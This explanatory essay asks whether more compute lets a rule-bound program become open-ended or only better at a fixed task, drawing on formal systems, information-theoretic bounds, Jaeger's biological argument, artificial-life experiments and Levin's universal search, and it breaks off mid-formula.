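# Does More Compute Make a Rule-Bound System Open-Ended, or Only Better at Its Task?

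## The question and the terms it needs

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer carries out, and its effect depends on the program. A chess program given a thousand times more compute plays stronger chess, but it still outputs only chess moves. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. As developers used more compute to train them, the models came to translate, summarise and write computer code, though nobody had listed those tasks beforehand. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, attribute the recent surge in general capabilities mainly to training on internet-scale data.

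People draw opposite conclusions from this contrast. Some think every computer program is like the chess program, a formal system that rearranges symbols according to rules, so more compute makes it stronger within those rules but never takes it beyond them. Others think the language model is the better guide, because a system that learns picks up abilities its designers never specified, and more compute widens the range of those abilities. The two camps disagree partly about machines and partly because they use words differently, especially "fixed" and "open-ended".

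### Formal systems and frames

A formal system, as the philosopher John Haugeland defined it in *Semantic engines* (1981), is like a game in which a player moves tokens according to rules. To define one, you only need to state the tokens, their starting position, and the moves the rules allow from any position. In noughts and crosses, for example, the tokens are the noughts and crosses, the starting position is an empty three-by-three grid, and the only move is to put your own mark in an empty square on your turn.

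Haugeland adds some conditions that the example easily meets. Nothing outside the grid affects the game, a square either holds a cross or does not, and deciding whether a move is legal requires checking only a finite number of squares. It follows that the game's appearance doesn't matter. Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and each tries to collect three that add up to 15. They are playing noughts and crosses, because when the nine numbers are arranged in a magic square, the triples that add up to 15 are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals.

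A formal system doesn't need a notion of winning. The Open University's *Formal systems*, course material built on the same definition, treats winning positions as an extra that makes games more interesting. But a program can only get better relative to a goal, so asking whether compute makes it better requires a slightly richer notion than a formal system. This report uses the term "frame" for what a task fixes in advance: a vocabulary (what the program can represent), a set of moves (what it can do) and a goal (what counts as success). In noughts and crosses, the vocabulary is nine squares, each empty or marked, so it can't express a third player or an opponent who wants to lose.

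Chess also has a vocabulary, moves and a goal. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018), which formalises chess for a proof checker, says that a specification of the game must represent arbitrary positions, the initial position, the legal positions, the legal moves, and the won and drawn positions. The first three belong to the vocabulary, and the won and drawn positions determine the goal. Mathematics has the same three parts. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) treats proving a theorem as a game whose positions are usually sets of formulae, whose moves are steps of inference, and whose goal is the formula to be reached.

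The examples differ enormously in size. Noughts and crosses has 765 different positions and 26,830 different games, counting rotations and reflections as the same. A computer can list them all, and perfect play on both sides always ends in a draw, so compute beyond a very modest amount cannot improve its play. Algebra also has a fixed frame, but it is inexhaustible. As Haugeland explains, a small stock of letters and signs yields indefinitely many formulae, and a single rule, such as cancelling a term that appears on both sides of an equation, covers all the formulae with the right structure.

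### What "fixed" can mean

A program can learn noughts and crosses by playing it. It keeps a table of how well each position has turned out and corrects the table by a set procedure after every game. Someone who calls this program fixed might mean that the rules of the task never change, since the aim is always to get three in a row on a grid of nine squares. They might mean that the learning procedure is fixed, since the program corrects the table the same way after the millionth game as after the first. Or they might mean that the processor's instruction set is fixed, which is the short list of elementary operations it can perform.

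All three descriptions are true of the program, but they have very different consequences, and the instruction set has almost none. Alan Turing proved that there are universal machines, which can imitate any other machine of their kind given a suitable program. Ordinary computers are universal machines apart from their limited memory. Haugeland concludes that one physical object is several machines at once, depending on the level of description: a processor shuffling bits, an interpreter for a programming language, a chess player. The chess program and the language model can run on the same processor, so the processor's operations cannot explain why the chess program outputs only chess moves.

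Turing (1950) asked how a machine that learns can change its rules, when its rules of operation should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that those rules never change. Learning alters other rules, which are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the noughts-and-crosses learner, the recipe corresponds to the constitution and the table to ordinary law. Turing added that a teacher will often be largely ignorant of what happens inside such a machine, which makes it odd to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

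This answers the claim that a program with fixed rules must have fixed behaviour, but not the further claim about its task. The noughts-and-crosses learner may keep surprising its teacher and still never do anything except mark squares. However, inferring a fixed range of tasks from a fixed instruction set requires a further argument.

### What the compute goes on

"More compute" is just as ambiguous. The answer depends heavily on whether the program uses it while solving a problem (run-time compute) or its developers use it beforehand to adjust the parameters, the stored numbers that determine how a learned system behaves (training compute).

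In chess, more run-time compute mostly allows a longer search. Haugeland calculated in 1981 that, with an average of 31.6 options per turn, one full move (a turn for each side) gives about a thousand combinations, five full moves give 10^15, and a typical game of forty gives 10^120. So a program that examines everything needs a thousand times more compute to look one full move further ahead. If the program could discard all but three options at each turn, five full moves would give only 59,049 combinations, and the same thousandfold increase would let it look a little over three full moves further. How much extra compute helps therefore depends heavily on how well the program selects. Either way, this kind of search doesn't change the program, which starts the next game with the same knowledge.

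Training compute can go into a single task or into more tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved through self-play (games against itself), and all of that training went into Go. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated three-dimensional world, drew on a space of 25 billion task variants. Hughes and colleagues cite results in which making the agent larger and adding tasks each helped it handle a wider range of environments. Language models fall between the two cases. Their basic training has one objective, predicting text, but people wrote that text while doing many different tasks. Saying that a model "got more training compute" therefore doesn't specify whether the compute went into one task or more tasks.

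Improvement at a single game usually appears as a gain in Elo, a rating scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect around 76 points from 100 games. The only quantity in the formula is the gap between two players of the same game. A program can gain a thousand Elo points without acquiring a single new task. The scale can also run out of room: two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game, and no amount of extra compute for one of them will open a gap.

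### Open-endedness, and two things it is easy to confuse with it

Elo measures the score, so a different notion has to do the work of saying whether a system keeps producing anything new. Hughes and colleagues offer one that is precise enough to argue with. They call a system open-ended, relative to a given observer, exactly when its successive artifacts are novel to that observer and also learnable. An artifact can be anything the system turns out over time: aircraft designs, research papers, successive versions of a game-playing program. Having seen the artifacts up to time t, the observer predicts the one that will arrive at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The conditions are:

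- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, the definition has two conditions. If the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. As the observer sees more, any given future artifact becomes easier to predict. A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns what static is like and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated kinds of static fails the second, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next.

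AlphaGo passes the test when the observers are expert human players. These players find its moves improbable and improve by studying them, yet later versions still beat them. But the result depends on the observer as well as the program. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in a program of this kind, and an average club player would eventually be unable to learn more from it.

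Taken literally, the novelty condition is also very demanding. A finite game has finitely many deterministic strategies, so the error of a fixed prediction about them cannot keep rising forever. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by counting a system as open-ended up to a time horizon. For AdA, they put that horizon at about a month of training, after which novelty began to level off. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition and places many current systems, such as language models with added memory, on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

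Being open-ended in this sense is different from being able to do many tasks. AlphaGo is open-ended even though it plays only one game. Language models do many tasks, but Hughes and colleagues deny that they are open-ended for an observer who can model their training data. In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) use the word for something closer to breadth, the capacity to adapt to problems substantially different from those in training. They look for the source of this capacity in a finite set of basic operations and rules for combining them. On their account, having a fixed set of operations does not limit the number of possible solutions.

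A stricter requirement is that a system change its own frame. *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that a fixed dynamical system can follow many trajectories while staying within a predefined space of possibilities, and that strong open-endedness requires changing the effective rules by which new states become reachable. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) likewise separates becoming more capable within a fixed language from building a new one with distinctions the old one could not produce. AlphaGo does not meet this requirement however well it plays, because it never adds a third colour of stone or another way to win.

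The reverse failure is also possible. A program that randomly redraws the rules of noughts and crosses before every game changes the frame it plays in, but it is no more learnable than the jumping television. A critic will object that the redrawing also follows a rule, so the program's real frame is the whole collection of games it might draw. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger goes further and holds that an algorithm only ever has one frame.

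There is a complaint about the definition from another side. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent could go on generating novel and learnable behaviour without getting any better at anything. They would rather count useful information. Their setting is the bandit, a repeated choice among actions whose payoffs depend on something unknown, θ. The "bit-equivalent" of an expected reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs, on average, to pick an action worth at least that much:

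B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all choices A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the average bit-equivalent of its rewards growing in proportion to time. This is impossible with finitely many actions, because the number of bits needed to choose among them is bounded. For example, a choice among nine options never requires more than log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, however long the agent plays.

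Zhu and Van Roy's positive example has an infinite row of switches, of which the agent may turn on any finite number. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so about one in six has a positive value. The reward is the sum of the chosen values plus noise. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this environment is open-ended, and that a variant with rewards of only 0 or 1 is too. Useful information can therefore keep accumulating even when the reward is capped. However, the agent has to suit the environment. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a guess from its current beliefs and takes the action that looks best under it, cannot choose an action here because no finite set of switches is ever the best. A method restricted in advance to a fixed number of switches reaches a limit.

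The rules of this environment can be stated in two sentences and never change, which counts against quickly inferring a closed future from fixed rules. But the environment needs infinitely many switches, which no physical machine has. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* treats this as the real difficulty, because every physical system is finite and must either run out of novelty or get some of it from outside.

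## The argument that a program cannot leave its frame

Jaeger's claim that an algorithm only ever has one frame is the conclusion of an argument from biology. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, developed it to show that no algorithm can have general intelligence, and Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applied it to language models. Stated as premises, it goes like this:

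1. An algorithm's world consists of its instructions, the computing environment it runs in, and the data that people give it.
2. Everything in that world is already well defined. Every problem has a starting state, a target state and a finite space of computations that might connect them.
3. An algorithm works by deduction. It can recombine what its world contains, but it cannot reach a property or relation that its world does not contain at least implicitly.
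4. Finding a new frame means finding such a property or relation.
5. So an algorithm cannot find a new frame, whatever its size.

The words "whatever its size" make this an argument about compute. Jaeger holds that agency depends on how a system is organised, so adding parameters, layers or training data does not change the conclusion.

The main example is an engine block. Engineers design it to drive a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight. Its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance and that no use follows from another. A program that keeps improving its estimate of how well engine blocks hold down paper will never find that they can crack coconuts. They grant that a planning program could find this use if someone had told it that the block has hard, sharp corners,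 that such corners break breakable objects, and that coconuts are breakable. On their view this doesn't count as a discovery, because the answer was already in the premises.

They compare a program's possibilities to Lego. The bricks can form a vast number of structures, or an unlimited number if the supply never runs out, but every structure joins the bricks in the same way. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that can't be predicted from any list of parts.

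### Small and large worlds

Jaeger takes the contrast between small and large worlds from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In a small world, such as a bet on a fair die, a person can list the possible states, the available acts and the consequence of each act in each state. In a large world, there is no such list. Information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and most problems need defining before anyone can solve them. Jaeger's example is a bacterium, which has to tell nutrients from toxins without being given those categories.

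Savage was writing about people, who make small worlds for themselves by ignoring most of what they could consider. He also remarked that nobody can plan a picnic or play chess by surveying every possible policy in advance, however narrowly they define the problem. So a world can be small in Jaeger's sense, with every problem well defined, and still contain far too many possibilities to check. Jaeger accepts that some well-defined problems are intractable. More compute can therefore still help a good deal inside a small world.

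The argument has older forms. Roli and colleagues credit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus with identifying the difficulty in 1965. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that programs need facts stated independently of any situation, whereas people are already in a situation and see what is relevant to it. Giving a program more facts makes its problem worse, because it must then work out which ones matter. The "frame problem" in logic is a related but narrower difficulty. Haugeland, who defined formal systems as self-contained, complained in 1979 that computers don't give a damn, because nothing is at stake for them. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith separated reckoning, which computers do superbly, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world beyond one's representations of it. Smith thought machine learning had improved on older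 programs because it does not start from a world neatly divided into objects, but he still classed it as reckoning.

These authors mix a claim about ability with a claim about caring. We can test whether a program can pick out what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation, but it is much harder to test whether anything matters to the program. Jaeger joins the two claims by holding that nothing can be relevant to a system unless something matters to it.

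### A ceiling on information

A mathematical version of the argument starts from a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(y) of a string y is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will print it.

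Take a fixed program p and an input x, and let y be what p has written after t steps. One way to print y is to write a longer program out of four parts. It contains a simulator of some constant size c, the program p, which takes |p| bits, the shortest description of x, which takes K(x) bits, and the number t, which takes about 2 log₂ t bits if the simulator has to be able to tell where the number ends. The shortest program that prints y cannot be longer than this one, so

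K(y) ≤ |p| + K(x) + 2 log₂ t + c.

Running time raises the ceiling only logarithmically, so more compute can add almost no new information in this sense. A run of 10^18 steps contributes about 120 bits, and a run a thousand times longer adds about 20 more, which is less than three letters of ordinary text.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, an October 2026 preprint most of whose authors work at the company GaiaLogic, uses the bound to argue that no fixed architecture can be open-ended. It considers a sequence of formal systems F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, each succeeding the last, and writes Hₙ for the history up to the nth. It assumes that every new system contains at least c bits, for some c greater than zero, that no program could compute from the history, plus a small allowance for bookkeeping. From this it follows that K(Hₙ) ≥ K(H₀) + cn, so the complexity of the history grows in a straight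 line. But a fixed program with a fixed start can only produce histories that satisfy

K(Hₙ) ≤ K(program and start) + 2 log₂ n + constant.

A straight line with a positive slope eventually overtakes any logarithm. If describing the program and its starting state takes a million bits, and each new system adds one bit, the sequence must end after little more than a million systems. The argument still holds if new bits arrive only occasionally, with long stretches of reorganisation between them, as long as the average number of bits added per system stays above zero.

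The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumption. The assumption requires results that nobody could compute from what came before, and a closed deterministic program produces only results that someone could. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* acknowledges that a short program can produce apparent novelty forever, for example with a pseudorandom generator, and that a short program can list every possible string. Levin's universal search lists programs in a similar way. Listing every string does not violate the bound, because a particular string of a million random bits appears only at a step whose number takes about a million bits to write. The paper excludes such lists, arguing that a procedure that rejects nothing makes no distinctions and that picking out one branch would require further information.

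However, a string that takes few bits to specify can take a long time to find. Suppose a program lists strings in order and stops at the first that passes a verifier, such as a proof checker. The program is short, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long or useful that output is. More compute lets the program run for enough steps to find it, but Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on running time, so it doesn't measure this benefit.

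The standard in the October 2026 preprint leaves out much of what people learn from mathematics. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and a program that derives theorems from them in a fixed order will never run out. The joint complexity of the first n theorems on its list is at most that of the axioms plus a term that grows like log n. By the preprint's standard, centuries of work from those axioms would have contributed almost nothing. Anyone who learns a difficult theorem will disagree, since they could not have found it just by looking at the axioms.

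### Information for someone with limited compute

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think that the mistake lies in assuming an observer with unlimited compute. For such an observer a program and its output are much the same thing, since running the program costs nothing. For anyone else they differ. Finzi and colleagues therefore restrict attention to programs P that run within a time limit T and look for the one that gives the shortest total description of some data X. The total is the length of the program plus the bits needed to encode the data with the help of its predictions:

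|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The length |P*| of the best program, P*, is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much compute can learn. The second term, evaluated for P*, measures how much still looks random to that observer.

On this measure, computation does create information. A good pseudorandom generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits while barely changing the Kolmogorov complexity. But under a standard assumption in cryptography, no observer can tell the output from coin flips in a reasonable time, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the apparent randomness rises by nearly the full difference in length. Still, random bits, like the television static, give an observer nothing to learn.

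An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which one of 256 fixed rules computes each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 gave periodic patterns that the networks learned almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity of its output was high. The three programs are almost equally short and ran for equally long, so neither the length of a program nor the compute spent on it determines how much there is to learn from its output.

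The estimates are rough. Finzi and colleagues use two methods that mostly rank data in the same order, but one typically gives values several times higher than the other. A high value also doesn't show what the structure is useful for. They stress that a model may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a given later task.

Another of their experiments bears on Jaeger's statement that the correlations a learning program finds are "fully precoded in the data". They generated random tables of how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each other symbol, and used each table to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The network saw the sequence and part of its table. To predict well, it had to read off the visible probabilities and estimate the hidden ones from the earlier symbols, and it learned to do both. The program that generated the data had the whole table, so it never estimated anything.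 The network therefore learned a method that was not used in generating its data, though a defender of Jaeger's statement can still reply that the need for the method was implicit in the process that generated them.

### Where new information can come from

Another way past the bound is to keep giving the program new input. The bound includes the term K(x), so it rises as the input x grows. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* lists outside information as one of four things that could change to sustain open-endedness, along with the system's language, its rules and its description of itself. Without outside information, changing the other three does not get past the bound, because a fixed program that computes its own changes is still one fixed program with a fixed start.

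The first premise, that people supply an algorithm's world, is weaker for a program connected to a camera or the internet, because it receives data that its designers have never seen. Jaeger replies that the designers still determined the sensors and the format, so the program has access to the world only through an interface that somebody else built. That is true, but a format restricts the incoming data much less than Jaeger's argument requires. A page of text allows only a few dozen characters, yet people have used them to describe things that nobody had thought of when the alphabet was fixed.

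Roli and colleagues make the related objection that an AI agent's behaviour depends entirely on its inputs and not on the history of its internal organisation. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* answers that a language model has plenty of such history in its gigabytes of trained weights and its long record of the current conversation. The commenter seems right as far as behaviour goes, since two networks with the same design respond differently to the same sentence if they were trained differently.

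The bound also fails to separate programs from organisms, a distinction the philosophical argument depends on. The derivation assumes only a finite description, a starting state and a rule that determines each next state. If physical law is deterministic and computable, a sealed room with a mathematician in it meets all three conditions. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* accepts that its theorem therefore applies to individual people as well as machines.

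The preprint also extends the theorem to groups. A finite number of finite agents that exchange messages form a larger finite system, which must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. As a remedy, the preprint proposes a shared memory of unlimited size, such as a library. This prevents the repetition but doesn't raise the ceiling on information, because closed deterministic agents and a library together are still a closed deterministic system. To raise the ceiling, the preprint has to assume that agents pick up different signals from their surroundings and pass them on, which is outside information again.

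If physics is not deterministic, organisms get bits that no program could have computed, but so does any computer with a hardware random number generator. Incompressible novelty is therefore easy for both people and machines to obtain, and it is not the kind of novelty this dispute is about.

### Fixed rules and new behaviour

A separate argument from the information bound is that an algorithm's world is well defined throughout and that the algorithm can only deduce. Turing discussed a similar, earlier argument in his 1950 paper. According to that argument, people cannot be machines because nobody could write rules telling a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing replied by distinguishing rules of conduct, which a person can follow, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature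 applied to a human body, such as that a man squeaks when pinched. People could lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still be governed by a complete set of laws of behaviour.

Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour counts against the premise that everything in an algorithm's world is well defined. The arithmetic in a neural network is exact, so its laws of behaviour are well defined, but that doesn't mean it has a definition of "heap" or a list of the circumstances in which it will call something a heap. It may apply the word consistently to large piles but not to three grains, and be inconsistent in between, as people are. Turing also warned that the laws can be hard to infer from the behaviour. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies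 to predict its answer to an untried number.

Conway's Game of Life is the standard example of fixed rules at one level producing new behaviour at another. It runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The rules never change and refer only to cells and their neighbours. Yet a pattern of five live cells called the glider reappears after four steps one cell further along the diagonal, so it seems to travel. Other patterns emit gliders at regular intervals, and enthusiasts have used streams of gliders to build a working computer inside the game.

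Someone who knows about gliders can predict parts of the Game of Life without working through every step. Finzi and colleagues treat this as the reason concepts like the glider are worth having. An observer with enough compute can apply the rule over and over, which takes a very short program. An observer with less compute does better with a longer program that identifies the moving patterns and predicts what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues define emergence by this difference, although they have not proved that the Game of Life meets their definition.

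Finzi and colleagues found something like this in an experiment with rule 54. One network predicted a distant future state directly, and another could work through the intermediate states one at a time. With modest compute, the direct network did better, and the structure it learned grew as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the measured structure dropped sharply, probably because that network had found the simple rule. More compute therefore led to richer concepts at first, but eventually made them unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues expect the second effect to be rare with natural data, where no short rule can feasibly be found.

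Roli and colleagues anticipate examples like the Game of Life. They say that a machine can surprise people even when everything it does follows from its rules, and that the surprise reflects our own limits. Jaeger calls this weak emergence, meaning that the result is hard to predict but no new rules have appeared. On this view, gliders were always implicit in the game.

The word "implicitly" in the third premise therefore has two readings, and the argument needs both. If a program's world contains only the properties that somebody wrote into it, the premise is false, because nobody wrote gliders into the rules of Life. If it contains whatever follows from its rules and data, the premise is true but excludes very little. A sufficiently detailed simulation of solid objects would contain the fact that engine blocks can crack coconuts, even if its programmers had never thought about coconuts.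 A program searching in that simulation could find this use by trial and error. Roli and colleagues would say that the program had discovered nothing new, even though it had gained the ability to open coconuts.

Evolution also challenges the fourth premise, that a new frame requires something not already contained in the old one. As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics have not changed since before life began. Under those laws bacteria appeared, then eyes, and then people who invent games. If physical law determines what happens, all this was implicit in the early universe, as gliders were implicit in Life, and a new frame can arise from what an old one contained.

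### Self-manufacture and embodiment

Jaeger responds by denying that organisms are computations. In his view, Turing's machine models a person calculating by rote, and treating it as a model of physics is a mistake. Most physical processes compute nothing, though people can write programs that approximate them.

On this account, organisms are distinctive because they make themselves. A cell's enzymes drive its metabolism, which supplies the materials for new enzymes. Enzymes work only when folded into the right shape, which requires a tightly regulated interior. That interior depends on a membrane and on proteins that pump substances across it, all of which the cell must also make. Each part that constrains the process is also a product of it. Biologists of this school call this arrangement organisational closure, and research on it remains active. *Genealogies of organizational closure*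 (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) follows the idea from logical paradox to mind in life. Jaeger argues that closure gives a cell the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it. A program has no such goal, because someone can store, delete and reload it without changing how it works.

The second part of the answer is embodiment. Engineers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can so that one machine can run any program, but in a cell the two are inseparable. If we compare the genome to the tape of a Turing machine and the enzymes to the head that reads it, the tape contains the instructions for building the head. These instructions are incomplete, because protein folding is a physical process that the genome doesn't encode. According to Jaeger, putting a program into a robot doesn't remove this difference between programs and cells, because the software did not produce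 the robot's sensors and limbs.

These differences between cells and computers are real, but they less clearly support the conclusion about frames. Self-manufacture may explain why some things matter to an organism, but a system could find a new use for an engine block without the engine block mattering to it. Similarly, a mathematician might need to be alive to care about a theorem, but a theorem found by a machine would be just as new.

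Jaeger also accepts that cellular automata have shown self-producing dynamics and that some formal systems have operations that rewrite their own rules. But he denies that a simulation of an organism could ever be complete, citing the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that a living organisation "has no largest model". Roli and colleagues compare this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. On their account, any formal model will miss some behaviour, and although one can extend the model to include it, the extended model will miss something else. They also mention that other researchers have modelled Rosen's diagram of a living system in a functional programming language. Even if Rosen is right, his result concerns a model that someone writes beforehand and never changes. A learning program extends its model as it goes, and anyone making the argument would have to show that it cannot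 keep doing so.

It also matters whether "cannot" means that something is impossible or that nobody knows how to do it. Jaeger uses both senses, sometimes saying that a language model never will set its own goals and sometimes that current architectures make this extremely unlikely. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, raises the same problem with a related argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that nobody can model the human brain mathematically. Rapaport replies that they show only that this is impossible in practice with present techniques.

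### Simulated evolution

The best evidence on the sceptics' side comes from artificial life, a field in which researchers let programs evolve in simulated worlds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1992, short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processor time. Ray started with a single self-copying program. Parasites soon evolved, which were shorter programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. In Avida, a later system, programs had a kind of metabolism and gained processing time by using resources.

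Neither system went on like this indefinitely. Roli and colleagues report that evolutionary simulations "always tend to get stuck at a certain level of complexity", citing studies from 2000 and 2003. They argue that this happens because the programs explore a huge space of combinations but never add to it. An Avida program, for example, can discover a new food source only because the researchers defined something as food when they set up the world.

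That explanation fits the facts, but so do others. The worlds were small, the computers of the time were slow, and the environments offered few problems that would reward greater complexity. A simulation that levels off may have exhausted its frame or its environment, and adding compute without enriching the environment would not show which. Tierra's parasites are also awkward for the sceptics. Ray specified copying and competition for memory but not parasitism, which became possible only when there were other programs to exploit. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that such results may surprise an observer, but they place them among the combinations that the world already allowed.

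*Computational Life*, a 2024 paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes an experiment that specified less in advance than Ray's. The researchers let random programs overwrite themselves and each other in a simulation. Unlike Ray, they did not start with a program that could copy itself, and no score rewarded copying. Self-copying programs tended to arise anyway, and more complex dynamics followed. In another very simple language, the researchers never saw self-copying programs appear, even though the language allowed them.

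This is evidence against Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, at least if persisting and multiplying counts as a goal for a bacterium. It isn't evidence against the claim about self-manufacture, because the programs in the soup did not build the interpreter that ran them. It also doesn't show that the soup would keep producing new things if it ran a million times longer.

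### What an experiment could decide

The argument's clearest prediction is that simulations will keep levelling off, however long they run and however rich their environments are. This should happen if every algorithmic world is confined to what its designers implicitly put there, and if this confinement causes the plateaus. A simulation that kept producing new kinds of organism far past the point where Tierra and Avida stopped would contradict the prediction, provided the researchers had decided how to count new kinds before the run.

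Roli and colleagues also make a prediction about a robot that has to open a coconut. The only tool available is an engine block, which the robot is using as a paperweight. By moving at random it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it cannot know that hardness will be useful and that pushing the block to the left will not. If the solution takes several steps and none of them brings a visible improvement, the robot cannot tell that it is making progress. They conclude that it can succeed only by "blind luck over some unknown time scale" or because somebody programmed the answer. An experimenter could test this by giving a robot or a simulated agent a task that takes several steps with unfamiliar objects, with no list of uses and a reward only at the end. Success well above the rate of random search would contradict the prediction. Their allowance for luck also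 suggests that the obstacle may be the length of the search. If so, compute and experience with other objects might shorten the search, and the argument would no longer hold for a program "whatever its size".

An easier test to run uses the riddle that Roli and colleagues offer as an example of changing perspective. Its rows of digits appear to obey a complicated equation, but the simple solution is to count the closed loops in the digits. A program that treats the digits only as numbers will miss it. Since a published riddle may be in a language model's training data, a fair test would need new puzzles that require the same kind of shift. Repeated success on those would be hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms cannot shift perspective.

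No experiment can test other parts of the argument. Whatever a program does, a defender can say afterwards that the result was implicit in its rules and data, and for a closed deterministic program this will always be true. Roli and colleagues also concede that observation may not be enough to tell a true agent from a good imitation. They defend the distinction by arguing that it explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves, so it should be judged as biology rather than as a forecast of what machines will do.

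The assumption in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* is untestable for a different reason. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compressing a history gives an upper bound on its complexity, but failing to compress it further does not show that no shorter description exists. So nobody could establish from the record that human science, for example, has the persistent algorithmic novelty that the theorem rules out for machines.

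## Universal search: a fixed program that reaches any well-defined problem

Universal search is the clearest example in theory of a short, fixed program that will eventually solve any problem with a checkable solution. More compute lets it solve more problems in the same time, rather than only raising its score on a narrow range of them.

Leonid Levin published the idea in 1973 in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, which considers tasks of the form "given x, find a y with a certain property", where y is not much longer than x and a program can check the property quickly. Finding a proof of limited length is one example. Levin stated, without proof, that every such task has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor. According to *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin's own account, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this too abstract to publish. He agreed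 to support it only if the paper also showed that several search problems are as hard as any other, the part that became famous.

### The algorithm

Universal search has four steps:

1. List all possible programs as strings of bits.
2. Run them all at once, giving a program of length l bits about 2^(−l) of the total time.
3. Whenever a program prints an answer, pass it to the verifier.
4. Stop at the first answer that the verifier accepts.

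The search works even though most of the programs print nonsense or run forever. If the programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, their shares of time add up to no more than the whole. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of factoring, where the verifier only has to divide the large number by the proposed factor and check for a remainder.

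Suppose that some program of l bits solves the problem in T steps, including the time to check its answer. It receives one step in every 2^l, so it finishes by the time the whole search has taken

2^l × T steps.

An ordinary computer cannot hold infinitely many half-finished programs in memory, so in practice the search works in rounds. In round i, it runs each program of length l < i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, then starts over with each step limit doubled. Restarting multiplies the total number of steps by at most about four.

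The factor 2^l depends on the program that solves the problem, not on the problem's size. So if there is a factoring method whose running time grows slowly with the size of the number, universal search factors numbers in the same time, up to this constant factor, even if nobody ever discovers the method. If a problem has no solution, universal search never stops, so it cannot report that none exists.

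### What the constant costs

If the solution program is 20 bits long and runs in 1,000 steps, the search takes 2^20 × 1,000, or about 10^9 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If the program is 100 bits long, the search takes 2^100 × 1,000, or about 10^33 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need 40 million years. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of code, and most useful programs are much longer.

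Levin has a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. The Kt complexity of a solution is the smallest value of

|p| + log₂ T

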